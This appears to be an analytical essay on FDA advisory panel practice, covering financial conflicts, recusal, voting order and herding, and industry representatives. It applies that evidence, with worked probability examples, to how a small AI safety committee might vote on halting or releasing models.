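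The researchers had ties to interested parties too. The Searle institute's board of overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that had threatened to sue the FDA to get more disclosure, and Eastern Research Group was working for the FDA. They drew different lessons but reported fairly similar numbers, with small average differences between members and few changed outcomes.

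In the most recent overview, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand cover 18 studies of panels between 1997 and 2022. They describe the evidence on members' votes as mixed, with some studies finding no significant association with financial ties. On balance, the average financial tie seems to shift votes slightly, if at all. The case for concern about close and exclusive ties is stronger, but it depends heavily on Pham-Kanter's study.

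### Money, expertise and belief

Even where financial ties correlate with votes, the money may not be the cause. Companies choose whom to hire, and they probably prefer capable experts who already think well of their products. Such experts might vote for more drugs even if nobody had paid them.

In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara used a statistical model of panel votes to try to separate skill from bias. Members with industry ties published more and won more government research grants. In the model, ties were associated with both a higher probability of voting for a drug and greater skill. Removing the ties had only a small effect on the chance of a favourable vote.

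The money at stake in a vote may also be less than it seems. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) found that panel meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the share prices of the companies they were supposed to affect. A member who owns a few thousand dollars of shares in such a company would usually gain or lose very little. This argument is weaker for consulting, since a consultant might hope that a helpful vote will lead to more work.

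Prior belief can affect a vote as much as a payment can. Two members of an AI committee might both consider a missed halt twenty times as bad as a false one, so they should vote to halt whenever the chance of danger exceeds 4.8%. One believes that 20% of the models the committee sees are dangerous, and the other believes 2% are. Both see the same evidence of danger, which is right 70% of the time. The first member's estimate rises to 36.8%, and she votes to halt. The second member's rises to 4.5%, just below the threshold, and he votes to release. Without better evidence he would always vote to release, as would a member whom the developer had paid to do so.

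The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* calls it "intellectual bias" when members have made up their minds beforehand. Financial disclosure forms cannot detect this bias. In AI safety, where well-informed people disagree widely about the level of risk, it may affect votes more than shareholdings do. It can favor halting a model as well as releasing it, since some experts would halt almost any model.

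### When a biased vote is the right one

A member who votes for every drug will be right whenever the drug is good. In 2005, all ten members with ties voted to keep Celebrex on sale. The FDA let it stay on condition that Pfizer run a large study (Michigan Public, 2018). In April 2018, a new panel considered the results and voted 15 to 5, with one abstention, that the trial had shown the drug's effect on the heart to be comparable to that of two older painkillers (FDAnews, *Joint Advisory Committee Votes Celebrex Trial Demonstrated Safety*). Some of the five objected that being no worse than other drugs did not make it safe.

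Testing whether conflicts lead to more wrong votes requires an independent standard of what is right. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes two that Golec and Cooper tried. The first was the stock market. Panels with conflicts made up most of the sample but produced only 42% of the approvals that surprised investors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors can predict a biased vote as easily as a fair one.

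The second standard was the FDA's eventual decision. Panels voted to approve 69.6% of the drugs in the sample, and the FDA approved 73.2%. For panels with conflicts, the figures were 70.0% and 75.2%. But Gaffney points out that similar totals do not mean the panels and the FDA approved the same drugs. With these overall rates, they could have disagreed on about 4 to 57 drugs in every hundred.

Gaffney also mentions earlier research that found the FDA took its panels' advice about 70% of the time. If that figure applied to this sample, it would be only 11 percentage points above the 59% agreement expected if the FDA and its panels approved drugs at these rates independently.

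The FDA uses its own judgment after a panel votes and can correct the panel's mistake, as it may have done with Bextra. OpenAI's committee may have nobody above it to notice if a conflict of interest changes the outcome.

### One biased member in a committee of five

Drug panels are also bigger than AI committees, so one vote is less likely to decide the outcome. Ackerley and colleagues counted an average of 12.4 members at each product meeting. In the earlier example, a member's vote decides the outcome in 26.5% of cases on a committee of five, but in only 7.9% on a committee of 13. Even if conflicts seldom change the outcome on a drug panel, the same bias could do so about three times as often on a committee of five.

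In the next table, four of the five members stay as they were, the fifth varies, and halting takes three votes. Two of the rows apply Pham-Kanter's odds ratios to the fifth member's odds of voting for release. This assumes that the ties caused the whole difference in voting and that ties to an AI developer would have the same effect.

| Fifth member | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted |
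|---|---|---|
| No bias | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| Bias of a member with ties only to the maker | 81.3% | 14.3% |
| Bias of a member of the maker's advisory board | 73.6% | 10.5% |
| Always votes to release | 65.2% | 8.4% |

A member with a typical conflict of interest only slightly lowers the share of dangerous models that the committee halts. A member with a close tie lowers it by about ten percentage points, and one who never votes to halt lowers it by nearly twice that. If two members always vote to release, the committee halts only 34.3% of dangerous models, because the other three must all vote to halt.

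Biased members' votes still provide information unless they vote the same way every time. A member with the advisory-board bias would vote to halt 31.9% of dangerous models and 7.9% of safe ones, so her vote to halt multiplies the odds of danger by about four, compared with 7/3 for an unbiased member's vote. When a member has a reason to want a release, the rest of the committee should give her votes to halt more weight than other members' and her votes to release less.

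### Recusal and the quota

If halting still takes three votes after the member with a conflict withdraws, her absence has the same effect as a biased vote to release, and the committee does no better than in the last row of the table.

An ordinary majority rule does not solve this, because a majority of four members is still three. A developer that wanted fewer halts could benefit from appointing people who would later have to recuse themselves.

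If the quota drops to two votes out of four, the committee halts 91.6% of dangerous models and 34.8% of safe ones. Whether this is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. If one model in five is dangerous, and failing to halt a dangerous model is nine times as bad as halting a safe one, then three votes is the right quota for the full committee.

| Committee | Loss per hundred models, in false halts |
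|---|---|
| Five unbiased members, three votes to halt | 42 |
| One recused, three of four votes to halt | 69 |
| One recused, two of four votes to halt | 43 |

Lowering the quota reverses nearly all of the loss caused by the recusal. If missed halts are even worse than assumed here, the argument for lowering it is stronger.

Another option is to replace the recused member. If the substitute judges as well as the other four, the committee's decisions will be no worse and the quota can stay the same. When the FDA recuses someone, it can look for a replacement among many doctors and scientists. An AI developer would need to appoint and brief a substitute in advance, since someone who joins a week before a release is unlikely to judge the evidence as well as the person she replaces.

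A committee might also keep the biased member and lower the quota to compensate for her bias. With the advisory-board bias and a quota of two, the five members halt 94.0% of dangerous models and 38.1% of safe ones, for a loss of 41. In theory, this is slightly better than an unbiased committee, but it requires knowing the size of the bias, which nobody would know for a particular member in a particular vote.

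### Disclosure and waivers

The FDA has often chosen to disclose a panel member's conflict of interest rather than exclude the member. Federal law generally bars members from matters that affect their own finances, but the agency can grant a waiver if the interest is not substantial or if the agency needs the member's expertise enough to justify the waiver. Four of the six members of the panel that recommended approving Vioxx in 1999 had waivers, according to the Searle Civil Justice Institute.

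Before 2002, the official who opened a meeting typically announced that a member had a waiver and gave no details. New draft guidance then called for disclosure of the type of interest, its value, and whether it involved the drug's maker or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance rose to 94% or more. The guidance did not cover the competitor's name, and the share of disclosures that included it fell from 54% to 1%. The rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed.

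The guidance also covered only meetings about specific products. The FDA classified the 2005 painkiller meeting as general, although the future of three named drugs depended on it. California Healthline's *Grassley Requests Information on FDA’s COX-2 Inhibitor Panel’s Financial Ties to Industry* reported that Senator Charles Grassley, who was reviewing the FDA's drug safety work, called the votes "justly or unjustly, tainted" and blamed the failure to disclose the ties fully. An AI committee could leave a similar gap by requiring disclosure for votes on particular models but not for votes on general safety rules.

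The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the current system in March 2026. Its report, *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), looked closely at 17 meetings of the panels that review opioids, held between 2018 and 2025. The 496 invitations to members led to 15 recusals and one waiver. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing companies.

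GAO's main complaint was that outsiders cannot tell how the FDA makes these decisions. The agency withdrew its guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 to update it and had not published a replacement by March 2026, although a 2012 law requires one. GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the new guidance and explain its current method in the meantime, and that it do the same for the guest speakers it invites. The health department agreed.

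Some connections fall outside the definition of a financial conflict. The FDA calls them "appearance issues" and can authorise a member to take part despite one. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the maker of the drug under review.

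The FDA publishes its financial waivers but has never published these authorisations. Its officials told GAO that government ethics rules generally prohibit publishing them. Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common these connections are but did not test whether they affected any votes. Indirect ties are likely in AI too, where a committee member may work for a university department or research group that a developer helps to fund. Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI's unpublished policies would count such ties as conflicts.

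Disclosure lets other people give a vote less weight and makes studies like these possible, but it does not change the committee's tally. On a committee that votes in secret, as OpenAI's seems to, the public could not compare members' interests with their votes.

### What strict bans cost

In 2007 Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers that the FDA could grant. Cooper and Golec found that the law effectively excluded members with conflicts, and that afterward the average expertise of panel members fell sharply and members voted for approval more often. If conflicts had been driving votes for approval, those votes should have become less common.

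One possible explanation is that experts are harder to impress, so a less expert panel recommends more drugs. Other things may also have changed after 2007, including the quality of the drugs that reached the panels, so a single change in the law is not enough to establish the cause. Congress removed the cap in 2012.

Recusal can deprive a committee of the expertise it most needs. Lurie and colleagues mention a meeting on whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart, where the panel had no cardiologist, partly because its only one had a conflict of interest. OpenAI's committee could easily face the same problem, since recusing Kolter or Christiano from a decision on misalignment would remove half of its specialists.

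*Conflicted scientists*, a survey of 92 members of 11 FDA panels, found that members generally considered the process impartial but acknowledged that it was hard to recruit qualified scientists without ties. Lurie and colleagues were more optimistic. At seven of the 16 panels they studied, no more than 20% of members' appearances involved a conflict, which suggests that the FDA could find independent experts if it tried harder.

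In the committee of five, a small loss of competence can do more harm than a small bias. Suppose the developer replaces the member who has an ordinary tie to it with someone who has no ties but is right only 55% of the time. The committee then halts 79.7% of dangerous models instead of 81.3%, and 20.3% of safe ones instead of 14.3%. The new member would have to be right about 61% of the time for the committee to halt as many dangerous models as before.

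When the tie is close, however, the weaker but independent member is slightly better. At a nine-to-one ratio of losses, the committee loses 53 with that member and 56 with the advisory-board member. This supports a rule that excludes people with large or exclusive interests in the developer and tolerates minor or past ones. The FDA's 2008 guidance took a similar approach, making members ineligible for a waiver if their combined interests exceeded $50,000.

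The FDA can also grant a limited waiver, which lets a member with a conflict join the discussion but not vote. An AI committee could do the same for a specialist who has a conflict, as long as it also fills her place or lowers the quota. The other members would still have to allow for possible bias in what she tells them, though Lurie and colleagues found no sign that members with conflicts swayed the rest of the panel.

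## From sequential to simultaneous voting at the FDA

Panel members with no financial interest in a drug can still influence each other's votes by voting first. Until 2007, members of the FDA's panels voted aloud and in turn, so everyone after the first voter knew how some colleagues had voted. The agency then switched to simultaneous voting. Researchers can compare hundreds of meetings from before and after the switch, which provides rare evidence from outside the laboratory of how voting order affects expert committees.

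### What the FDA changed

Under the old procedure, members voted one at a time around the table. Each member stated their name and vote, often with a comment, and passed the microphone on. From the end of July 2007, members all voted at once, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. They stated their votes for the record and explained them only after the count.

The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gave two main reasons for moving from sequential to simultaneous voting. Later voters might follow earlier ones, perhaps without noticing, especially in front of a passionate audience. Comments made during the vote could also change how members understood the question, so that they were no longer all answering the same one.

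*Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) uses meeting transcripts to show that some members voted with their colleagues against their own view, and that some wanted to hear the others before voting. In 2003, a panel member reviewing the lung drug Ariflo thought the answer to one question should be no, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". At the same meeting, another member asked to pass and listen to the others first. The chair agreed, but joked that not everybody could do that.

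In a 2006 vote on whether Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis, panel members did not all answer the same question. The official count was eight no, seven yes and one abstention, but four of the seven yes votes applied only to the short period that the trial had covered. Another member asked whether they could vote yes for the short term and no for the long term. The chair insisted on one answer, and the member voted no. So members with much the same opinion were counted on opposite sides. The 17–15 vote to let Vioxx return had a similar flaw. Urfalino and Costa classed four of the 17 yes votes as conditional, for example on a lower dose.

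A committee deciding on an AI model could make the same mistake if one member votes to release it and another votes to release it only to trusted customers. The committee should turn each condition into a separate proposal before anyone votes.

### Herding in a committee of five

Suppose the five members from the earlier example vote in turn. Each has separate evidence that is right 70% of the time, three votes decide, and dangerous and safe models are equally common. Each member votes for whichever answer seems more likely, given her own evidence and the votes so far. If both answers seem equally likely, she follows her own evidence.

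The first member has only her own evidence to go by. The second also follows his own evidence, because the first vote can at most cancel it out. If both vote to release the model, the third member knows of two pieces of evidence for release, which outweigh a single alarm of her own, so she votes to release regardless of what she has seen. The fourth and fifth members learn nothing from her vote, so they do the same. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the process starts again with the third.

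The committee now makes the wrong decision 18.1% of the time, compared with 16.3% when everyone votes at once. The difference is small because the order changes the outcome only when the first two members agree and the other three all have evidence for the opposite decision. That happens in 4.4% of cases, and the first two are right in three out of ten of those.

Herding has a much larger effect on the tally:

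| Result | Simultaneous: how often | Simultaneous: majority is right | Sequential: how often | Sequential: majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 98.6% | 58% | 84.5% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 92.7% | 24% | 84.5% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 70.0% | 18% | 70.0% |

A unanimous simultaneous vote reflects five pieces of evidence and is nearly always right, whereas a unanimous sequential vote reflects only two. In 71% of the unanimous sequential votes, at least one member's own evidence contradicted the result. A chief executive who saw a 5–0 vote for release without knowing that members had voted in turn would be far too confident that the model was safe.

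Herding is reasonable for the individual member. The third voter is right 78.4% of the time and the fifth 81.9%, compared with 70% if they had relied only on their own evidence. But when members herd, their votes don't reflect their own evidence, so the committee loses that information.

Larger panels lose more accuracy when they vote sequentially. With 13 members, the error rate is 6.2% under simultaneous voting and 15.6% under sequential voting, because votes cast after herding starts add no information. The FDA's panels, with about 12 members at a typical product meeting, therefore had more to gain from the switch than a committee of five would.

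### Why the order should not matter in theory

The members in this example each try to cast the correct vote. A member who cares only about the committee's decision should think more like the strategic juror described earlier and ask when her vote would matter. With five members and majority rule, her vote matters only if the other four split two against two. Their evidence then cancels out, so she should follow her own evidence. If she votes third and has heard two votes for release, her vote can matter only if the last two members both vote to halt, so the votes she has heard should not sway her.

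*Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* (Dekel and Piccione, 2000) proves a general version of this for voters who are all in the same position and choose between two options. If a voting strategy uses their information and none of them has reason to abandon it in a simultaneous vote, then none has reason to abandon it when they vote one after another, in any order.

Herding is still possible, because a strategy can be stable without being the one that people use. *Herding with Collective Preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2011) shows that herding can arise even among people who think ahead about how others will respond. Experts on a public panel also have a personal reason to herd, because their names are attached to their votes and being wrong may be less embarrassing if everyone else was wrong too.

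### How many FDA votes followed earlier ones

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) analysed 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs between 1996 and 2014. The vote was unanimous on 48% of questions under sequential voting and 29% under simultaneous voting.

Unanimity alone does not prove herding, because the drug may be obviously good. Newham and Midjord used a statistical model to separate the two explanations. It assumes that each member has some private information and a personal standard of proof, and that some members look only at their own information while others also take earlier votes into account.

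The simultaneous votes show how much members agree when nobody can follow anyone else, which helps to estimate how accurate and how cautious they are. The order of the sequential votes then indicates how many members were herding. If a run of yes votes makes the next yes more likely than the members' accuracy and the quality of the drug would predict, the difference counts as herding in the model. In the sequential votes, members voted in seating order, and Newham and Midjord found no link between where a member sat and characteristics such as education.

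They estimate that about half of the members were willing to take earlier votes into account. Only about 9% of sequential votes went against what the member would have chosen alone, because earlier votes often pointed the same way as the member's own view or were not strong enough to outweigh it. An earlier version, *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), found that 46% of members considered earlier votes and that 17% of those herded, which comes to about 8% of all votes. In the five-member example, where everyone is willing to herd, the figure is 14%.

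Temporary members were more willing to herd than regular members (55% compared with 38%). Regular members may know the procedure and the subject better, or feel more secure about disagreeing. This is mildly reassuring for a standing safety committee, although new members might defer to the others at first.

Newham and Midjord also estimated that panels were more accurate with simultaneous voting than with sequential voting. The gap was largest when members had poor information, as is likely when a committee judges misalignment, or when they naively assumed that every earlier vote reflected only the voter's own view. However, they measured accuracy by whether someone who had seen all the votes, and drew the right inferences from them, would reach the correct conclusion. In a small committee, whether the majority is right depends much less on the voting order.

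Urfalino and Costa's results also suggest a modest effect. In their smaller sample, the share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36% after the switch, while the share with a non-unanimous majority of at least 75% rose from 24% to 35%. Together, the two kinds made up about 70% of votes both before and after. Most likely, the switch mainly let one or two doubters on each panel dissent, and seldom created an even split.

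### What happened to the discussions

Members know the voting procedure from the start of a meeting, so it can affect what they do before the vote. Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou studied this in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, using transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. They argue that a member who expects to hear her colleagues' votes and reasons before giving her own has less need to speak during the discussion. If everyone votes at once, she has to find out beforehand what the others know.

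The study measured how varied each discussion was using software that represents words as points in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. A meeting that sticks to one subject produces a tight cluster of points, and one that covers many subjects produces a wider spread. After the switch to simultaneous voting, the points were more spread out, with the variance rising by about 3.3% per dimension on average.

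After the switch to simultaneous voting, the share of questions that mentioned a voting member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Quieter members contributed more, so speaking time became more equal. The tone became more positive, and speakers differed less in how confident they sounded.

In this sample, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. After adjusting for product type, panel make-up and other differences, Chan and Markou estimate that it fell from 44.5% to 32.1%. They attribute just over half of this adjusted fall to the more varied discussions. Their estimate of the remaining effect, which could include herding, was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

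This does not rule out the herding that Newham and Midjord estimated. An imprecisely estimated effect can still be real, and the division between discussion and herding depends on a strong assumption. A drug with complicated risks will probably lead to both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote, whatever the procedure. Chan and Markou adjusted for several signs of difficulty but could not measure difficulty fully. The word map also measures how varied the discussion was, and a panel can discuss many subjects without learning anything useful.

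Even so, the change in behaviour matters for AI committees. In the five-member example, where members' evidence is fixed, simultaneous voting reduces the error rate by less than two percentage points. If it also makes members question each other more, the benefit could be much greater.

### Did the recommendations improve?

Chan and Markou followed up on 215 new drugs that a panel had recommended and the FDA had approved. They counted a recommendation as a mistake if the drug later left the market because it was unsafe or ineffective, or if the FDA added or strengthened a boxed warning, its most serious safety warning. These mistakes correspond to missed halts of AI models.

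| What happened after approval | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| FDA added a first boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| FDA strengthened an existing boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The panels recommended 67% of drugs before the switch and 72% after it, so they did not reduce such mistakes simply by rejecting more drugs. Nobody can count the good drugs they wrongly rejected, because those drugs rarely reach the market.

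In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan described decisions made by simultaneous voting as "more than twice as effective". Too few drugs were withdrawn to support that. If the switch had made no difference, six or more of the eleven withdrawals would still have come from the earlier group about one time in ten. The earlier drugs had also been on sale for longer, so their problems had more time to appear. When Chan and Markou allowed for this and for differences between meetings, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant.

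More cautious labelling by the FDA could also explain that fall. Before the switch, 39% of the drugs had a boxed warning from the day of approval, and afterwards 53% did. With more drugs carrying a warning from the start, fewer would need a first one later, however well the panels had voted. Combining the last two rows of the table avoids this problem. The FDA added or strengthened a warning after approval for 29% of the earlier drugs and 14% of the later ones. This is still a large fall, although some of it must reflect the later drugs' shorter time on sale.

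The other difficulty is that every panel switched at the same time, so no group kept the old procedure for comparison. The FDA was under pressure after the Vioxx scandal, and it tightened its rules on financial ties in the same period. Chan and Markou's results held when they compared only the three years on either side of the switch, and when they compared meetings with the same chair. These checks deal well with changes in panel membership, but less well with a general increase in caution at the FDA.

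Urfalino and Costa point out that the switch also replaced spoken votes with raised hands or buttons, so members could no longer attach conditions. Abstentions rose from 0.5% to 4.1% of votes, perhaps because members who would once have said "yes, but" now abstained. Chan and Markou do not count a vote as unanimous if anyone abstains, so the rise in abstentions may explain part of the fall in unanimity they found. It cannot explain all of it, because Newham and Midjord found a similar fall using only yes and no votes.

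Together, the studies provide good evidence that simultaneous voting reduces unanimity, fair evidence that it improves discussion, and weaker evidence that it prevents bad approvals. But the procedure adds almost no burden, so a committee does not need strong evidence to adopt it.

### Who speaks first

Under simultaneous voting, members cannot see each other's votes before casting their own, but they have still heard the discussion. Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, examined meetings of the FDA's heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005 at which members disagreed. Some of these meetings used sequential voting and others used simultaneous voting. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority under both procedures, although the evidence was weaker for simultaneous voting (p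 = 0.045, against 0.0058 for sequential).

Simple herding would produce the opposite pattern. In the five-member example, the lone dissenter in a 4–1 vote is always one of the first two voters, because later members join the majority. One explanation is that early speakers set the terms of the discussion and win over some of their colleagues, so late speakers who disagree have less chance to persuade anyone. But seating determined the speaking order, and if the panel's chairs tended to seat certain kinds of people at the far end, those people might have dissented wherever they sat. The study also covers only one panel.

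Broniatowski thought trying to eliminate such influence was a mistake. "Someone has to speak first", he said, and committees would do better to learn to use the influence well. RAPS (2013), a membership organisation for specialists in regulation, suggested that the FDA might randomise the speaking order.

On a safety committee, the first person to speak will often be the chair or the member who knows most about AI. Suppose one of the five members is right 80% of the time and the others 70%. If the expert votes first and the others reason as before, they all follow her, because her evidence is stronger than any one of theirs. The vote is then always unanimous, and the committee is right 80% of the time, the same as the expert alone. If she votes last, it is right 83.7% of the time, and if everyone votes at once, 86.3%.

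The others still need to hear what the expert knows. Urfalino and Costa distinguish reasons, which members should share, from judgements, which they should form for themselves. An expert could begin by explaining what a test measured and how a model might have cheated on it, and withhold her view on the release until everyone has voted. This takes some discipline, since the way she describes the evidence will often reveal her conclusion. For the rest of the discussion, the committee could vary who speaks first between meetings.

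### Written judgements and a second vote

Unlike members of an FDA panel, four or five people who have worked together on a committee for years can probably guess each other's votes, and they have to keep working together afterwards. Chan and Markou suggest that disagreeing may have worse consequences for members of a permanent committee, which would make a good procedure more valuable. They add that the procedure might matter less where a committee meets in private and faces little scrutiny. In their data, panels whose members had attended more meetings together had more varied discussions, so familiarity may also make people more willing to speak up.

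Members who vote simultaneously at the end have already heard each other's views, so the best time to record independent opinions is before the discussion. Each member could read the evidence and privately write down her estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous, with her main reason. The FDA studies did not test this step. The argument for it comes from the herding example, in which most unanimous votes include at least one member with contrary evidence. Written judgements would reveal that evidence if members write them separately and have not all relied on the same briefing.

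A probability is more useful here than a yes or no. If five members each see a 15% chance that a model is dangerous, all five would say no when asked whether it is probably dangerous. But if failing to halt a dangerous model is twenty times as bad as halting a safe one, the threshold for halting is only about 5%. In 1992 an Institute of Medicine committee discussed a similar idea for the FDA, which was to have panel members vote on a scale, for example from one to nine. According to Urfalino and Costa, the committee found the idea intriguing but too novel, and preferred yes-or-no votes that forced members to make up their minds. A safety committee can do both by collecting members' probabilities before the discussion and holding a vote after it.

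The discussion itself is worth keeping. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) uses transcripts of FDA panel meetings from 2007 to 2020 to estimate that panels' recommendations would generally become much less accurate if they had less time to question the FDA's staff and the drug's maker. The paper's statistical model assumes that members all learn from the same public answers, which resembles a safety committee questioning a developer's staff. Changing the membership or the rule for ending the discussion helped some panels and harmed others.

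If members write down their judgements before the discussion, the committee can compare these with the votes afterwards, see who changed their minds, and ask why. Learning that a test was faulty is a good reason for a member to change her mind, but being outnumbered is a good reason only if she thinks her colleagues had separate evidence.

The panel that reviewed Bextra in 2005 shows how a second vote can go wrong. Two members had given unclear answers the first time, so the panel voted again, and ten members changed their votes. Abstentions fell, apparently because a colleague had complained about their number. To limit this kind of pressure, a safety committee could circulate members' written reasons before the discussion, without names or totals. Members would then know which arguments they had to answer without knowing which side was ahead.

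The committee should also decide in advance which vote counts. The FDA lets the chair or the official running the meeting call another vote on a reworded question. On a safety committee, a chair with that power could keep rewording the question and calling votes until the result changed. It would be safer to allow one final vote after discussion and reopen the matter only if new evidence arrives.

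### Secret or attributed votes

A secret ballot would also have prevented herding, but the FDA rejected that option in its 2008 guidance because it wanted the public to understand each expert's opinion and know whose it was.

Urfalino and Costa suggest three more reasons for not using a secret ballot, which they infer from the panels' circumstances. First, the FDA's critics mostly worried that experts shared the drug companies' interests, and secrecy would have made that harder to detect. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham observed in 1791 that a secret ballot protects voters whom somebody else could reward or punish, but does nothing about voters who gain from the result itself. Second, the tally would have revealed everyone's vote whenever a panel was unanimous, which was about half the time. Third, the panels existed partly so that the public could watch experts make up their minds.

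Both influences Bentham described could affect a safety committee. A member who owns shares in one of the developer's suppliers gains from a release however she votes, and a secret ballot would hide the connection between her shares and her vote. A member who fears losing her seat if she votes to halt an important model might vote more honestly in secret. But secrecy offers little protection in a group this small. If a committee of four splits three to one, each member of the majority has only three colleagues to suspect, and the discussion will usually have made it obvious who dissented. Rules that prevent management from removing a member because of her vote would protect her better.

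Members could instead keep their votes secret until everyone has voted, then show each other their votes and reasons. This prevents herding and lets the majority ask a dissenter what she has seen. Publishing the votes immediately would expose members to pressure from investors and the press, and might reveal confidential details about the model, but never publishing them would stop outsiders from comparing votes with members' financial interests. A reasonable compromise would be to immediately give the named votes to a regulator, such as the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit, and publish them after a fixed delay.

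## Industry representation on drug and air-quality panels

Simultaneous voting limits how much panel members sway each other, but it doesn't affect who the members are or what they hear before they vote. An industry can influence a panel through voting members, nonvoting members, or testimony. Panels on air pollution and vaccines show that the official who appoints and dismisses members can have more influence than an industry has through any of these routes.

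### The FDA's non-voting industry representative

For many years, nearly every FDA panel had one member who represented manufacturers. According to an FDA web page archived in 2009, this representative speaks for the industry as a whole, not for the company whose product is under review. Industry groups normally choose the person, under the rules in Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. Subpart E—Members of Advisory Committees*. A 1997 law required the seat on new drug panels, and the FDA chose to add one to its existing panels. GAO notes that by law the representative must come from a part of the industry that the matter under discussion does not directly affect.

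According to LegalFix's *Rights and responsibilities of nonvoting members of advisory committees*, the industry representative can vote only on procedure, such as approving minutes or setting meeting dates, and can see trade secrets only under certain conditions. FindLaw's copy of the same rule also bars non-voting members from giving presentations at the panel's hearings, engaging in "unseemly advocacy" or trying to exert undue influence on their colleagues.

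The limits on conflicts of interest do not apply to the industry representative on an FDA panel. The FDA explains in a regulation, reproduced by LegalFix, that because the representative speaks for an interest and has no vote, a financial stake in the industry is "too remote and inconsequential" to matter. This is hard to reconcile with another FDA statement, quoted by Kanter and Mankowitz, that a member's main impact comes from contributing to the discussion. If that is right, taking away the vote removes the smaller part of the representative's influence.

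A person without a vote could still influence the committee of five from the earlier examples. Suppose a sixth person attends without a vote and has a one-in-ten chance of talking each alarmed member out of voting to halt. With three votes needed to halt, the share of dangerous models that the committee stops falls from 83.7% to 73.3%, and the share of safe ones from 16.3% to 12.6%. The committee would miss about as many dangerous models if, instead, one of its five voters had the bias of a member of the maker's advisory board.

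The same person could also improve the decision. If she talked members out of a third of their false alarms and left the real ones alone, the committee would still stop 83.7% of dangerous models but only 5.8% of safe ones. The value of the seat therefore depends on whether its occupant is better at correcting mistaken concerns than at talking members out of justified ones, and a panel would find it hard to tell which she was doing at the time.

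Nobody seems to have measured which of these the industry representatives on FDA panels do. BioPharma Dive reported that they give their views alongside the other panelists but do not usually lead the discussion.

### The limit on company employees since 2025

In April 2025 the FDA announced it would stop appointing employees of the companies it regulates to its panels wherever the law allowed. Marty Makary, then the agency's new commissioner, said having them as members was "a cozy relationship that is concerning to many Americans". These employees could still attend meetings and present their views like anybody else. The agency allowed rare exceptions when only a company employee had the necessary scientific expertise.

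The reaction to banning industry representatives from FDA advisory committees was muted, according to BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’*, because the representatives had no vote and a 1997 law still required some of them.

The policy is now part of the panels' charters. FDA's *Advisory Committee; Gastrointestinal Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal* (February 2026) and *Advisory Committee; Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal* (August 2026) have the same wording. Neither panel can have a company employee as a member unless the panel is expected to deal with matters for which a statute requires an industry representative. Even then, the commissioner decides for each meeting whether to invite the representative.

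BioPharma Dive reported that Makary told an interviewer he would replace company employees with patients and family caregivers whenever the law permitted. This could increase the industry's influence, because patient representatives on drug panels normally vote and many belong to groups that take money from drug companies. Kanter and Mankowitz found that 58.8% of the patient representatives in their sample were active in an advocacy organisation. On the heart-drug panel, a patient representative had ties to a company-funded group at 52.6% of meetings. Many of these affiliations were not disclosed at the meetings. The section of the FDA's disclosure form that should reveal them, "Other Involvements", takes up about 2% of the form. A known industry employee without a vote may be less of a problem than a voting member with undisclosed industry ties.

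The panels may also have lost some influence. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA's decision matched the panel's recommendation 262 times out of 298, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025). McKenzie (2026) reports in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* that the agency held only seven panel meetings in 2025 and went against three of the votes, twice by approving a drug the panel had voted against. Seven meetings are too few to establish a trend, and the agency is entitled to disagree with its advisers.

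Strict rules for one panel achieve little if the agency can put the question to a different group, as the FDA can. GAO mentions five "expert panels" that the FDA convened in 2025, which agency officials consider exempt from the law on advisory committees. Leah Rand, who studies the FDA's panels at Harvard Medical School, told the Harvard Gazette that some recently convened groups had apparent intellectual conflicts of interest.

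### Who speaks at public hearings

Members of the public can address an FDA panel before it votes, and companies often help them attend. Rand and her colleagues examined 1,481 testimonies from 1,217 people at meetings on drug approvals from 2015 to 2023. According to Mass General Brigham's *Those with Positive Experiences or Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory*, 43% of the speakers disclosed a conflict of interest. HealthDay (2025) reported that 155 of the 161 meetings had public speakers, and that 82% of speakers supported approval, 11% opposed it and 7% were neutral.

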